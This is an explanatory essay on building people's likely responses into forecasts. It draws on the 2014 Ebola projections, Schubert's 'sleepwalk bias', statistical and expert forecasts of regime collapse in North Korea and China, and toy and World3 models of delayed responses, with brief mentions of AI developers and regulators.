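# Modelling how AI developers and regulators respond: adaptation in forecasts of their behaviour

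## What it means for a forecast to include responses

Adaptation is a change in an actor's behaviour, rules or methods in response to an actual or expected pressure. Any forecast about a government, a company or a population makes some assumption about adaptation, often without stating it. Forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) make many such assumptions, because the technology's course depends on how frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, respond to an accident or a new law, and on how regulators respond when those companies move faster than the rules. The difficulty is older than AI, and epidemics illustrate it well because health authorities count cases every week and anyone can compare the counts with the forecast.

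In September 2014 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published projections for the Ebola epidemic in West Africa. Meltzer and colleagues at the agency made them with a spreadsheet model called EbolaResponse, assuming that trends would continue without a scale-up of effective interventions. For Liberia, the model was fitted to cases reported up to 28 August and projected about 226,000 cases by 27 December. The reported count on that day, according to CDC's *Updating the Estimates of the Future Number of Cases* (2015), was 8,012, about one twenty-eighth of the projection.

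In the model, a patient in a treatment unit infects an average of 0.02 other people a day, a patient at home or in a community centre with some precautions 0.03, and a patient with neither isolation nor the prospect of a safe burial 0.3. The course of the epidemic therefore depends almost entirely on how quickly people stop nursing the sick and burying the dead without protection, and the projection assumed no further change in this behaviour.

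Liberians did change their behaviour. Fast, Mekaru and colleagues (2015), in *The Role of Social Mobilization in Controlling Ebola Virus in Lofa County*, simulated the outbreak in one northern county person by person, with treatment capacity growing as it actually did. When they fitted the model to June and July and held behaviour constant, half of the runs reached 13,411 or more reported cases by 1 November, whereas the county reported 623. The model fitted the whole curve only when an awareness campaign led people to seek treatment sooner and give up unsafe burials. That version also had two more parameters, and the June and July version was fitted to only seven weekly counts, so the direction of the result is more reliable than the figure of 13,411. Adaptation also may not explain the whole gap. *Exploring the contribution of exposure heterogeneity* examines another possible reason, which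 is that some people were far more exposed than others. A virus that spreads through the most exposed people first will slow down afterwards even if nobody changes their behaviour.

CDC used the same model and the same assumption to project about 7,600 cases in Sierra Leone by 27 December, and the country reported 9,409. A forecaster who had concluded from Liberia that alarming projections are twenty-eight times too high would have expected about 270.

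### Forecasts, conditional forecasts and warnings

The CDC's projection is a static forecast, which holds the actors' behaviour constant while conditions change. An adaptive forecast gives the actors' likely responses explicit probabilities, sizes and delays. Including a response does not guarantee that the forecast will be right. *Inference and Forecast of the Current West African Ebola Outbreak* presents a "no change" forecast and an "improved" one that assumed a speculative cut in transmission. It reports that both were too high for Liberia. The "improved" forecast included a response but underestimated its size.

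A conditional forecast gives the probability or date of an event, assuming that some other event does or does not happen. Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, ran a pair of such forecasts on when artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of what people can, would arrive. The forecasters' date was May 2030 if three AI laboratories constrained their capabilities before 2026, and April 2028 if they did not. Only fifteen people took part, so the dates are weak evidence, but the two-year gap illustrates what an adaptive forecast needs, which is an estimate of how much later the event comes if the laboratories respond. The forecast also needs the probability that they will respond. Metaculus' *Will three or more Frontier AI Labs issue a joint statement* (2023) put the chance of a joint commitment at 0.5% at one point. Weighted by that probability, a gap of two years shifts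 the expected date by about four days. The laboratories made no such commitment, and Metaculus annulled the "if yes" half of the pair.

A warning states what will happen unless someone acts, rather than what the speaker expects to happen. CDC's most quoted Ebola figures were warnings. The agency estimated that, without additional interventions or changes in behaviour, Liberia and Sierra Leone would have about 550,000 cases by 20 January 2015, or 1.4 million after a correction for under-reporting. CDC's *Questions and Answers* on the estimates calls them "a warning and a call to action". The press round-up in KFF's *CDC Report Estimates Up To 1.4M Ebola Cases By January 2015* includes a New York Times headline that gives the 1.4 million figure without the condition, while CNN's article stated the condition in its opening sentence.

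*Perspectives on model forecasts of the 2014–2015 Ebola epidemic in West Africa* gives the final count as 28,610 reported infections and 11,308 deaths. The forecast of 550,000 was far too high if it was a prediction. If it was a warning about what would happen without interventions, the final count can't test it, because the interventions took place. A drawback of warnings is that someone who issues nothing else can never be proved wrong.

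Turning a warning into a forecast requires a reaction function, a rule specifying what an actor does in each situation or after each move by another actor. The optimistic scenario in CDC's January 2015 update was simpler. It moved 10% of the unprotected cases into safer care every 30 days, regardless of how the epidemic was developing. With a reaction function, that share would have risen and fallen with the case count. For a frontier developer, the function would include which findings make the company stop a training run. *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reported that OpenAI halted the training of an advanced model in August 2026 over concerns about security and about whether its models behave as intended. A forecaster who had only extrapolated the pace of earlier releases would have had no way to represent that decision.

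### Sleepwalk bias

Stefan Schubert (2016), in *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk*, called the static error "sleepwalk bias". He argued that people often underestimate how much others will do to avoid a bad outcome, and so predict too often that the world will sleepwalk into disaster. Marx predicted that the ruling classes would fail to avert a bloody revolution, one of many forecasts of regime collapse. Others predicted environmental disaster and the exhaustion of resources. Before 2000, people feared the Y2K problem, in which computers that stored years as two digits would fail at the turn of the century. Schubert holds that in most or all of these cases a catastrophe was possible, and that people prevented it through determination and ingenuity.

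Schubert sees two main causes of the error. One is cognitive, since extending a trend is easier than reasoning about what people will do to stop it. The Covid pandemic provided a later example. Caution and restrictions tend to tighten when cases rise and relax when they fall, and *We might be missing some key feature of AI takeoff* suggests that a forecaster is more likely to notice this "control system" by writing out a detailed scenario than by reasoning from doubling times. This is openly a guess, but it fits Schubert's account of the cause.

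The other cause is that speakers and listeners confuse predictions with warnings. Schubert attributes this only partly to carelessness. "If nobody acts, there will be a disaster" is a weak warning when everybody knows that somebody will act. "There will probably be a disaster" is more alarming, so it does more to prompt the action that proves it wrong, and people may predict disasters for that reason. In practice, he thinks, they slide between the two readings, and the resulting "prediction-warnings" look too pessimistic when treated as bets. *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* builds on his post and recommends conditional predictions, since a forecast that specifies the response does not have to predict a response that the forecast itself may change.

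Schubert meant the argument to apply to existential risks, or threats to humanity's survival. He concluded that sleepwalk bias is one reason to be somewhat less worried about them, though other reasons may outweigh it. People who study these risks may also have already noticed the bias and overcorrected for it. He warned against relaxing, because optimistic predictions can be self-defeating too.

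After the first round of comments, he added a list of conditions under which actors really are likely to sleepwalk. Some make it hard to recognise the danger in time. The catastrophe may arrive too fast for anybody to react. It may be unclear whether it will come, or the key people may be unable to observe it, as in the financial crisis of 2008 and possibly with advanced AI. The danger may also be visible but not salient enough, especially to voters, to displace more immediate concerns, and he gives climate change as an example. The remaining conditions make it hard to act once people have identified the problem. Conflict can hinder action, as it did before the First World War, and so can free-riding, where each party leaves the effort to the others. The problem may also be technically harder than anybody thought.

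Schubert also guessed that people do not distinguish enough between cases where sleepwalking is plausible and cases where it is not, so their predictions of sleepwalking vary less than actual sleepwalking does. This guess is more useful to a forecaster than the bias itself because, if it is right, discounting all gloomy forecasts equally would not correct the problem. Doing so would have improved the forecast for Liberia but worsened the one for Sierra Leone.

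### Adams's rule and the counterexamples

The same discussion covered a much stronger claim, the cartoonist Scott Adams's Law of Slow Moving Disasters, which holds that humanity always finds a way to avoid a slow-moving disaster it can see coming. His examples were global nuclear war, the end of oil, the ruin of the American economy by debt, and the famine Malthus predicted, which better farming averted. Schubert replied that his own claim was weaker. Adams's law was about what happens all things considered, whereas Schubert claimed only that people on average expect sleepwalking more often than it occurs, which is compatible with it occurring a good deal.

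Adams's examples do not hold up well. Malthus said that food would run out if population grew without limit, which never happened. The Soviet Union's peaceful collapse came as a general surprise, so it is hardly a case of people foreseeing a disaster and avoiding it. A shrinking deficit still adds to the debt. One commenter asked how many items on the list had been real disasters in the making rather than alarms that the media enjoyed raising. The same question applies to Schubert's examples. If most computers would have survived the year 2000 unrepaired, then the people who predicted chaos misjudged the danger rather than the response, and Y2K is no evidence of sleepwalk bias.

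Commenters also cited disasters that happened even though people saw them coming, including the Second World War, the destruction of major fisheries, and the killing of the native peoples of North America. They cited climate change too, though another participant disputed that the disaster had happened yet. The destruction of the fisheries is enough to contradict a rule that people avert disaster whenever they see it coming.

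Such cases count for less against Schubert's weaker claim than they seem to. One commenter offered the First World War, Hitler's invasion of the Soviet Union, the *Titanic* and the crash of 2008 as examples of the opposite bias. Schubert answered that a disaster people sleepwalked into is a forecasting error only if somebody had predicted that they would act. The crash of 2008 may meet that condition. According to the commenter, private traders believed that the monetary authorities had brought the business cycle under control, and so felt free to be reckless. In such a case, relying on a response helps to cause the danger.

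A Wilson Center report on slow threats argues that people seldom act on slow problems, even those that attract attention, because human brains did not evolve to respond to large, gradual dangers. This is nearly the opposite of Adams's rule, and the evolutionary explanation would need to account for the cases in which people did act.

Examples can't establish how often people respond. One commenter said that would require a representative sample of predictions and warnings, followed up to see what became of each. He added that this is hard to do, and nobody in the discussion could point to such a sample. Until there is one, any claim about whether people usually respond is an impression formed from memorable cases, and averted disasters are perhaps less memorable than those that happened.

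### Four questions about an expected response

Without a general rate to rely on, a forecaster has to look at the particular actor. Four questions cover most of what can go wrong:

1. Does the actor notice the danger?
2. Does it want to act?
3. Can it act?
4. Does the action take effect in time?

The questions about noticing, ability and timing restate Schubert's conditions. The question of whether an actor wants to respond adds incentives, which his list covers only through salience and free-riding. An actor may see a danger and still gain from not acting, because the harm falls on others or because a rival would benefit from its restraint.

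Lofa County shows how much the answers can differ. The large outbreak began in late May 2014. Residents at first resisted the response, sometimes violently, so willingness was missing for a while even though the danger was plain. The treatment units expanded greatly in mid-August, but in simulations by Fast and colleagues, this alone could not have controlled the outbreak. The awareness campaign began to change behaviour about six weeks in, and weekly cases started to fall roughly a month later. The response delay is the time between the appearance of a pressure and the moment a response takes effect. It matters most when the threat grows exponentially. At the doubling time of about 20 days that CDC gave for Liberia and Sierra Leone together, another 60 days of delay multiplies the cases by eight.

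### A small example

Suppose a government has a 0.6 chance of coming under severe pressure, and severe pressure brings collapse unless there is an adequate response. The static forecast of collapse is 0.6. If the chance of an adequate response, given the pressure, is 0.7, the adaptive forecast is 0.6 × (1 − 0.7) = 0.18, because collapse requires both severe pressure and no adequate response.

That is a great improvement on 0.6 if the 0.7 is right. If the true figure is 0.3, the forecast should have been 0.6 × (1 − 0.3) = 0.42. The table repeats the calculation for other values. Its last column gives the probability of a yes required on each of the four questions if all four probabilities are equal and each is conditional on a yes to the questions before it.

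| Chance of an adequate response | Forecast of collapse | Needed on each of the four questions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (static forecast) | 0.60 | – |
| 0.3 | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.84 |
| 0.7 | 0.18 | 0.91 |
| 0.9 | 0.06 | 0.97 |
| 1 (Adams's rule) | 0.00 | 1.00 |

If a response requires four steps and a forecaster gives each about a 75% chance, the implied probability of the response is only about 30%. For that probability to reach 70%, each step would need a chance above 90%. Multiplying the steps can also make the estimate too low, since a government that fails at the first attempt may try again, and another actor may step in.

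Near the forecast of 0.18, an error of 0.1 in the chance of pressure changes the forecast by 0.03, while the same error in the chance of a response changes it by 0.06. Two people can therefore agree about the danger and still disagree widely about the outcome. Much of the dispute over whether society will react to AI has this form. *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk* quotes a comment by Schubert, who expects people to react far more strongly to harm from a new and poorly understood technology than to an oil spill. The calculation also simplifies by holding the chance of pressure fixed at 0.6. A government that sees the pressure coming may act early enough to lower that chance as well.

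## Forecasts of regime collapse and their record

Researchers have come fairly close to assembling a representative sample of forecasts about the fall of governments and following each one up, which is hard to do for disasters in general. They have ranked almost every country by its risk of instability, year by year, and compared the rankings with what happened. Individual experts have also predicted the collapse of particular regimes, and the failed predictions allow a closer look at what those regimes did to survive.

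### A model with four inputs

Goldstone, Bates and colleagues, in *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability* (2010), studied every country with more than 500,000 people from 1955 to 2003. Their definition of instability covered civil wars, genocides and other mass political killings, and "adverse regime changes", which are sudden losses of central authority or shifts to more radical or less democratic rule. They found 141 episodes in about 7,500 country-years (one country observed for one year), so an episode began in only 1.9% of them.

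Their model has four inputs, and the type of regime matters most. The researchers sorted governments into five categories according to how the chief executive gains office and how freely people can compete in politics. The categories are full autocracies (such as North Korea and China), partial autocracies, partial democracies with "factionalism", partial democracies without it, and full democracies. Factionalism means a polarised, winner-take-all struggle between blocs. Other things being equal, the odds of instability two years later were about 37 times as high in a partial democracy with factionalism as in a full autocracy (95% confidence interval 13.5 to 101). The other inputs are infant mortality relative to the world average, armed conflict in at least four bordering states, and severe state discrimination against a minority.

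Because onsets are rare, Goldstone and colleagues borrowed the case-control method, which medical researchers use to study uncommon diseases. They took the 117 onsets with usable data and matched each with three stable country-years from the same region and year. For an African country where instability began in 1969, they picked three African countries that had been stable from 1965 to 1971 and compared all four using data from 1967, which gave the model its two-year lead. They then used regression to find the weights that best separated the onsets from their matched controls, and set the cut-off so that the model made errors at about the same rate in both groups. The model correctly classified 80.3% of the onsets and 81.8% of the controls.

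None of the model's four inputs records what a government does once it is in trouble. Past responses still affect the weights, because the countries that stayed stable include those whose governments faced a threat and dealt with it. The researchers' theory also depends on a government's ability to respond. In their view, a united and competent regime can defeat any insurgency, and rebels win where divisions among the elite have paralysed the state. Regime type therefore partly measures whether a government can act. In effect, the model's forecasts are based on the average past response, which is reasonable as long as governments and their opponents keep behaving as they did.

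### Why 80% accuracy produces mostly false alarms

A quarter of the country-years in the case-control sample preceded an onset, compared with about one in fifty worldwide. The table applies the model's accuracy to 1,000 country-years at different base rates (how often an event has happened in comparable past cases).

| Base rate of onsets | Onsets flagged | Stable country-years flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
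|---|---|---|---|
| 25% (the case-control sample) | 201 | 137 | 60% |
| 10% | 80 | 164 | 33% |
| 1.9% (the world, 1955–2003) | 15 | 179 | 8% |

At the real base rate, there are 981 stable country-years for every 19 onsets. The model catches 80.3% of the onsets and misclassifies 18.2% of the stable country-years, so it would produce about 15 correct flags and 179 false ones. For half the flags to be correct, it would have to classify more than 98% of the stable country-years correctly.

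Goldstone and colleagues also ran a more realistic test. They ranked all eligible countries each year from 1995 to 2004, using weights estimated only from earlier years, and treated the top fifth as forecasts of instability. Of the 21 onsets in that decade, 18 occurred in the top fifth. The top fifth also included 233 country-years without an onset, so about one alarm in fourteen was correct. Forecasting stability everywhere would have been right 98% of the time, against 81% for the model, but would have missed every onset.

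The ranking was still informative. Instability followed in 7.2% of the flagged country-years, about 24 times the rate in the others (0.3%). That is a good reason to watch the flagged countries more closely, but not to predict that any one of them will collapse.

Later work has not removed the difficulty. In *Explainable models for forecasting the emergence of political instability*, Baillie, Howe and colleagues (2021) built a model with three inputs and judged it by the area under the precision-recall curve, a measure that penalises false alarms heavily when events are rare. Their one-year model scored 0.108, compared with 1 for a perfect ranking and roughly the base rate, 0.02 in their data, for a random one.

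### The decline after 2004

Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues (2019), in *The Future is a Moving Target*, tested the 2010 model over other periods and found that its predictive power varied substantially. It was highest in 1995–2004, the decade Goldstone and colleagues had used for validation, and relatively poor in more recent years. They found that the decline was not due to the Arab uprisings alone, although these broke out in autocracies and the model rates full autocracy as the safest category. They found similar problems in a model of nonviolent uprisings and in one of armed conflict, and concluded that the drivers of instability change over time.

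One possible reason is that regimes adapted. If governments had learned to survive conditions that used to bring them down, the model would produce more false alarms, and there would be fewer onsets for a given level of risk. Onsets did fall from 35 in 1965–74 to 17 in 1995–2003, even though the number of independent states had risen. But that fall came too early to explain the decline in the model's accuracy, which was at its best in the later period. The Arab uprisings also produced the opposite error, because governments that had looked fairly safe fell. Opponents of a regime adapt as well, and a model trained on older rebellions may not detect the conditions for a new kind.

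Some of the decline may appear only because the peak was overstated. Goldstone and colleagues re-estimated the weights for each year of their test, but they had already chosen the four inputs using data up to 2003, which included 17 of the 21 onsets in the test. The model placed three of the four new onsets in the top fifth, which is encouraging but a very small test. Baillie and colleagues suspect that several earlier models were overfitted, meaning they fitted accidents of their data along with real patterns.

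Chance and poor data may also have contributed. The model caught 18 of 21 onsets, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 64% to 97% for its true rate, so the true rate could have been 70% and the result for that decade partly luck. According to Baillie and colleagues, the discrimination index behind one of the four inputs has not been updated since 2009, so anyone applying the model to later years needs old values or a substitute.

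Bowlsby and colleagues showed that the relationship between the inputs and instability had changed, but any of these explanations could account for that change. Testing the adaptation explanation would require data from before and after 2004 on what governments did under pressure, such as purges, concessions and payments to the army.

### North Korea

Forecasts of North Korea's collapse became common in the early 1990s, when Russian aid stopped and the economy shrank. They multiplied after the country's founder, Kim Il-sung, died in 1994, and again after a famine killed a million or more people. Byman and Lind collected several of these forecasts in *Pyongyang's Survival Strategy* (2010). In 1994, some Clinton administration officials reportedly supported supplying North Korea with nuclear reactors because they expected the state to collapse before anyone had to deliver them. In 1997, the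 commander of US forces in Korea said the country would "disintegrate", and a team of government and outside experts gave the regime no more than five years.

Byman and Lind attribute the regime's survival to six tools that autocrats use in many countries: restricting social groups, controlling ideas and information, using force, buying off the elite, extracting help from foreign governments, and organising the army and security services so that they cannot easily stage a coup.

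Much of this system of control was in place well before 1994. The government had abolished independent organisations, put every household into a neighbourhood group under an official's watch, and punished whole families for one member's disloyalty. A static forecast that accounted for these facts would have rated a revolution unlikely without predicting any adaptation. Part of the forecasters' error was therefore to misjudge the existing regime, as well as what it would do next.

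The rest was a response to the crisis. During the famine Kim Jong-il, the founder's son, protected the people whose support he needed. Residents of the capital sometimes received double the rations of people in the provinces, and scholars and aid workers estimate that most deaths occurred in about 35 rural counties that the World Food Programme was not allowed to enter. In 1997 Kim moved power from the ruling party to the army. Smuggling and counterfeiting grew during the decade, and by one estimate illicit trade reached 40% of the value of legitimate exports. The forecasters had reasoned from the condition of the whole economy and left out the government's ability to decide who would bear the hardship. Because of that ability, even a terrible famine need not endanger the regime as long as the army and the security services were fed.

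Foreign aid also helped the regime survive. From the late 1990s North Korea obtained more than $6 billion in aid from South Korea, the United States, China and Japan. These governments feared both its nuclear programme and the consequences of a collapse, including refugees, unguarded nuclear weapons and a clash between Chinese and American troops. If fear of a collapse contributed to the aid, the forecasts of collapse were partly self-defeating.

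After Kim Jong-il died in December 2011, Victor Cha, a prominent American expert on North Korea, wrote in the *New York Times* that "North Korea as we know it is over" and that the regime would collapse within weeks or months. Burton, in *Kim Jong-un's decade in power*, traces this forecast to a belief that the young heir was not up to the job. Cha had left out what the new leader might do to stay in power. Kim Jong-un purged potential opponents, had his uncle and half-brother killed, and built a nuclear missile force that made it much harder for the United States to remove him.

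He had considered China's role. His article was titled "China's Newest Province?", and Sino-NK's *Kim Jong Il Supine, the Opining Commences* (2011) cited it as an example of the fantasies in which many analysts were living. But China's support was already visible. According to Asia Centre's *Gaming North Korea* (2012), China greatly increased its economic influence in North Korea in 2010–11 while United Nations sanctions tightened, and Chinese leaders seemed to endorse the coming succession.

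More than a year before Kim Jong-il's death, Byman and Lind argued that a revolution or a coup remained unlikely. They thank Cha, among others, so he had presumably heard the argument. Burton holds that Cha and others who wrongly expected the regime to collapse persuaded the Obama administration to adopt "strategic patience", a policy of waiting rather than negotiating with a government that might soon be gone.

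The predictions continued in 2017, when Thae Yong-ho, a senior diplomat who had defected, declared that Kim's days were numbered because outside information was reaching the population. In The Diplomat's *The Long History of Predicting North Korea's Collapse*, the political scientist Robert Kelly says one reason such claims persist is that many social science theories imply that a country like North Korea must either change or collapse. A forecaster who trusts those theories can treat each year the regime survives as a delay in the outcome they predict.

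### China

In October 2001 the lawyer Gordon Chang defended his new book, *The Coming Collapse of China*, in a published debate. In *Chang's Reply* (Chang, 2001), he forecast that the People's Republic would fall "within a decade and maybe within five years". He pointed to insolvent state companies and banks, corruption, daily protests, and the shock of joining the World Trade Organization.

Chang did consider how the Communist Party would respond. He thought it could keep the economy going for a while with government spending, but that its next leaders would be unprepared and it would not give way to popular demands. "The Party will just stiffen and then collapse," he wrote. In this reaction function, the actor does the same thing in every situation. He also argued that it hardly mattered whether officials did the right things, because they were running out of time.

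In 2003 the political scientist Andrew Nathan offered a different account, "authoritarian resilience", to explain why the party had not collapsed as its Soviet counterpart had. He emphasised that the regime had become more institutionalised. It had developed rules for succession, promoted officials more on merit, divided responsibilities among specialised bodies, and given citizens some ways to complain. The handover from Jiang Zemin to Hu Jintao, which began in 2002, passed without the split that Chang had expected. A 2013 volume edited by Martin Dimitrov extended the idea to the communist states that outlived the Soviet Union (China, Vietnam, Laos, North Korea and Cuba) and attributed their survival in large part to continual adaptation.

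Such accounts are weak because almost any surviving government has changed something, and a researcher who already knows that it survived can call the change an adaptation. They help with forecasting only if somebody identifies the adaptation beforehand. A few people came close in Chang's case. In the same debate, Sutter argued in *The Chinese Regime Will Endure* that predictions of the regime's end were premature. The next year the sociologist Jieh-min Wu argued in *Issues & Studies* that the dictatorship would go on because people saw no alternative to it. The review that follows Wu's, *A Coming Collapse or a Regime Effective in Managing Dissent?* (2002), credits Chang with identifying much of China's economic trouble, including its debt. Chang could be right about the pressure and wrong about the outcome, as one would expect if he had misjudged the regime's response.

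Chang admitted at the end of 2011 that his prediction had been wrong, and immediately forecast that the party would fall in 2012. David Shambaugh, a more cautious scholar, published a book in 2008 that took a rather favourable view of the party's ability to adapt. But in *The Coming Chinese Crackup*, Shambaugh (2015) announced that the endgame of communist rule had begun. He expected a "protracted, messy and violent" end and would not rule out a coup against Xi Jinping (Richburg, 2015).

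Shambaugh counted the regime's own response, intensified repression, among his five signs of its vulnerability because he believed it showed insecurity. China Digital Times' *The Endgame of Communist Rule* (2015) summarises the five signs. An article in The Diplomat countered that Xi's anti-corruption campaign and his drive for the rule of law seemed to have increased popular support for the leadership. Shambaugh may have left out the possibility that these measures would work.

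Repression is hard to use as evidence because both frightened and secure governments engage in it. It should change a forecast only to the extent that one kind of government represses more often than the other. Finding out would require comparing regimes that fell after a crackdown with those that survived one. Shambaugh's essay relied on a reading of a single case.

### Collapses that few people foresaw

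Byman and Lind supported their account of North Korea with examples from the Middle East. They wrote that American aid of almost $2 billion a year helped Egypt's government win public goodwill and maintain its security services, and that brutal policing kept the Assad family in power in Syria. Their article appeared in the summer of 2010. In January 2011 Tunisia's president fled the country after four weeks of protest, and in February Egypt's president resigned after eighteen days. Syria was soon at war. Their theory had led to a good forecast for North Korea but gave little warning of the upheavals in Egypt and Syria.

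Iran had surprised observers in a similar way. On the last day of 1977, President Carter, visiting Tehran, praised the country as an island of stability. In hindsight, Goldstone and colleagues date the start of its revolutionary period to October 1977, so the crisis was already under way when he spoke. The shah left in January 1979. The communist governments of Eastern Europe fell in 1989, which astonished most specialists and many participants.

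The economist Timur Kuran explained in 1991 why such events are so hard to see coming. People living under a repressive government hide what they think, a habit he called preference falsification. Each person has a threshold, the share of the population that must openly oppose the government before he or she joins in. Suppose ten people have thresholds of 0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 and 100%. The person with a threshold of zero protests alone, because 10% of the population is not enough to bring out anyone else. If one of the two people with a threshold of 20% then becomes slightly angrier, and that threshold drops to 10%, this person joins too. Opposition rises to 20%, which draws in the next person, and so on until nine of the ten are protesting.

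Before the first protest, nobody could have told these two societies apart by their public behaviour. The ruler would have the same difficulty as the forecaster, because the repression that keeps people quiet also hides their views from the government. In terms of the four questions about a response, such a regime may be willing and able to act but not notice the danger until it has only days or weeks left.

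Kuran's account also explains why a forecast like Chang's can sound convincing and still be wrong. Chang argued that Chinese citizens concealed their discontent, that text messages could bring crowds together almost instantly, and that only a few people would be needed to bring the party down. All of this could be true whether the party collapsed next month or survived another fifty years. Hidden thresholds are a reason to distrust confident forecasts of stability in an autocracy, but they don't show when it will collapse.

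A statistical model can miss these cases for a simpler reason, which is that its definition of instability excludes them. Goldstone and colleagues did not count a peaceful transition to democracy as instability, and their list includes only one of the East European revolutions of 1989, the violent one in Romania. A country rated low risk in their model could still undergo the kind of collapse that ended communist rule in Poland or Czechoslovakia. Comparing the model with expert predictions that a regime will fall is valid only if both refer to the same event.

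Their results also suggest that adaptation does not always protect a regime. A full autocracy that holds competitive elections but keeps tight control of political participation becomes a partial autocracy, where the odds of instability are about six times those in a full autocracy. If it opens further and its politics split into hostile factions, it enters the most dangerous category. Because these figures compare different countries, they do not establish how much risk a given reform adds, but Goldstone and colleagues warn that institutional reform is often destabilising. A forecast that accounts for adaptation therefore has to allow for responses that make collapse more likely.

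In a 2010 letter to *Nature*, Peter Turchin, who applies mathematical models to history, predicted growing instability over the next decade in the United States and Western Europe, which most people considered secure. He cited stagnating wages, rising public debt, and more graduates with advanced degrees than suitable jobs. He added that societies could avert such crises, for instance by making taxes more progressive, so the letter was partly a warning. In 2020 he and Andrey Korotayev reviewed the forecast and reported that demonstrations and riots had increased in the United States and several West European countries after a long decline.

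The forecast deserves some credit because it got the direction right when extending the earlier trend would have got it wrong. It is much weaker evidence for the theory. Turchin had not attached a probability or a size to the increase, and he was assessing his own prediction. A rise in protest over ten years can also have many causes, including the financial crisis that had begun before he wrote. Many historians doubt that societies follow regular cycles of the kind he describes, and one successful forecast for a group of closely connected countries can't settle that dispute.

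### What a list of failed forecasts leaves out

The failed predictions about North Korea and China do not establish that experts underestimate regimes, because a list of failed predictions includes only collapses that were predicted but did not happen. Calculating an error rate requires four numbers: predicted collapses that happened, predicted collapses that did not, collapses nobody predicted, and cases in which people correctly expected survival. Goldstone and colleagues could report all four for their test (18, 233, 3 and 992, respectively).

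The omissions are unlikely to be random. Few people remember Sutter's forecast, because nobody has a reason to return ten years later to an article that correctly said a government would stay in power. Jieun Baek, who wrote a book on North Korea, points out in The Diplomat's history of the predictions that the media are quick to take up dramatic accounts of collapse. Readers may therefore see collapse predicted more often than experts as a group expect it, and writers who later mock the predictions again select the most dramatic ones.

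Repeated forecasts about one country are also not independent. If North Korea survives, every prediction of its fall is wrong, so twenty failed predictions may contain little more information than one. Long survival does not prove that the risk was negligible, either. A regime with a constant 2% chance of falling each year has a 55% chance of lasting thirty years. With a 5% annual risk the chance is 21%, and with 10% it is 4%. North Korea's survival for three decades after 1994 is strong evidence against forecasts that it would fall within months or a few years. It is much weaker evidence against a forecast that put the annual risk at 5%.

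It can be hard to decide which forecasts failed. Cha's and Chang's did, because the periods they named ended with the regime still in place. Shambaugh declined to say when communist rule would end, so there is no date by which his forecast can be judged false. George Tenet, the director of the CIA, also set no deadline when he warned in 2000 that dangerous change in North Korea could come at any time.

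The Soviet dissident Andrei Amalrik wrote a book asking whether the Soviet Union would survive until 1984, and it survived until 1991. An opinion article on Israel National News defends Chang by pointing out that Amalrik's date was wrong by less than ten years. An error of seven years is small compared with the almost seventy years the state lasted, but large for anyone who had made plans for 1984. Amalrik had not said in advance how large an error he would accept, so readers can score the forecast as either a success or a failure.

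## What a response does to a model of collapse

Chang and Shambaugh argued in prose, so a reader cannot easily change their assumptions about the Communist Party's response and see how much of the forecast still holds. A mathematical model makes this possible, and even a very small one can separate the size of a response from its delay, which verbal forecasts tend not to distinguish.

### A toy model

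Let x be the pressure on some system, such as debt, pollution or public anger. It starts at 0 and rises by 10 a year, and the system collapses when x reaches 100. If nobody responds, that happens in year 10. Now suppose that people push back once the pressure passes 50. Each year they remove half of the excess over 50, but they act on a reading that is d years old:

x(t+1) = x(t) + 10 − 0.5 × max(0, x(t−d) − 50)

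With a delay of one year, the pressure still climbs to 70 in year 7. People then act on the reading of 60 from year 6 and remove 5, so the pressure rises to 75 instead of 80. A year later they act on the reading of 70 and remove 10, which cancels that year's growth. The pressure peaks at 75 and settles at 70, where half of the excess equals the yearly increase.

| Delay in years | Highest pressure | What happens |
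|---|---|---|
| No response | 100 | Collapse in year 10 |
| 0 | 70 | Climbs towards 70 and stays there |
| 1 | 75 | Settles at 70 |
| 2 | 85 | Swings up and down, then settles at 70 |
| 3 | 95 | Keeps swinging between about 40 and 95 |
| 4 | 100 | Collapse in year 10 |

With a delay of four years, the first reduction would arrive in year 11, a year after the collapse, so making the response stronger would not help. A prompt response can also fail if it is too small. If people remove only a tenth of the excess, with a delay of one year, collapse comes in year 11, a year later than it would with no response.

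In year 9 the pressure is 90 whether the delay is three years, four years, or nobody ever responds. A forecaster with nine years of perfect data on the pressure could not tell these cases apart, and would need other evidence about the response, such as earlier crises or the actors' plans.

### World3

People have argued for fifty years about the same two properties of the best-known model of collapse. In 1972 Meadows, Meadows and colleagues published *The Limits to Growth*, which described runs of World3, a simulation of the world economy. They had built it at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for the Club of Rome, a private association concerned with global problems.

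World3 tracks population, food production, industrial output, pollution and the remaining stock of non-renewable resources. Two feedback loops drive growth: more people have more children, and more factories produce more output, some of which is used to build further factories. Other loops limit growth. Hunger and pollution raise the death rate, and as the richest deposits run out, mining takes a larger share of capital. In the "standard run", which continues the historical pattern, mining eventually takes so much capital that investment no longer replaces worn-out machinery. Industry then shrinks, and so does farming, which depends on industry for fertiliser and fuel.

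American Scientist's *Computation and the Human Predicament* describes the model's persistent pattern as overshoot followed by collapse. Overshoot needs a delay, as in the toy model. Pollution takes years to do its full damage, and a population with many young people keeps growing long after families become smaller. The Club of Rome's page on the book by Meadows and colleagues attributes overshoot to "decision delay" and adds that society could easily solve the problem if it decided to act.

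Meadows and colleagues tested several deliberate responses in *The Limits to Growth*. One run holds population constant after 1975 by setting the birth rate equal to the death rate, but industrial capital keeps growing and resource depletion still causes a sudden industrial collapse. A more optimistic run assumes that the world recycles three quarters of the resources it uses, cuts pollution per unit of output by three quarters, doubles crop yields and adopts effective birth control. Growth still ends in decline before 2100. The model stabilises only when technology is combined with limits on population and capital. If the same limits are introduced in 2000 instead of 1975, they come too late to prevent shortages of food and resources.

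In those runs the modellers switched the technologies on at a fixed date, whatever the state of the simulated world. The later editions made technology adaptive, improving when resources run short or pollution passes a desired level. It also requires capital and, in the 2004 edition, takes 20 years to come fully into use. With all these technologies at work, the simulated world stays fairly prosperous for much of the century and then declines as their costs mount.

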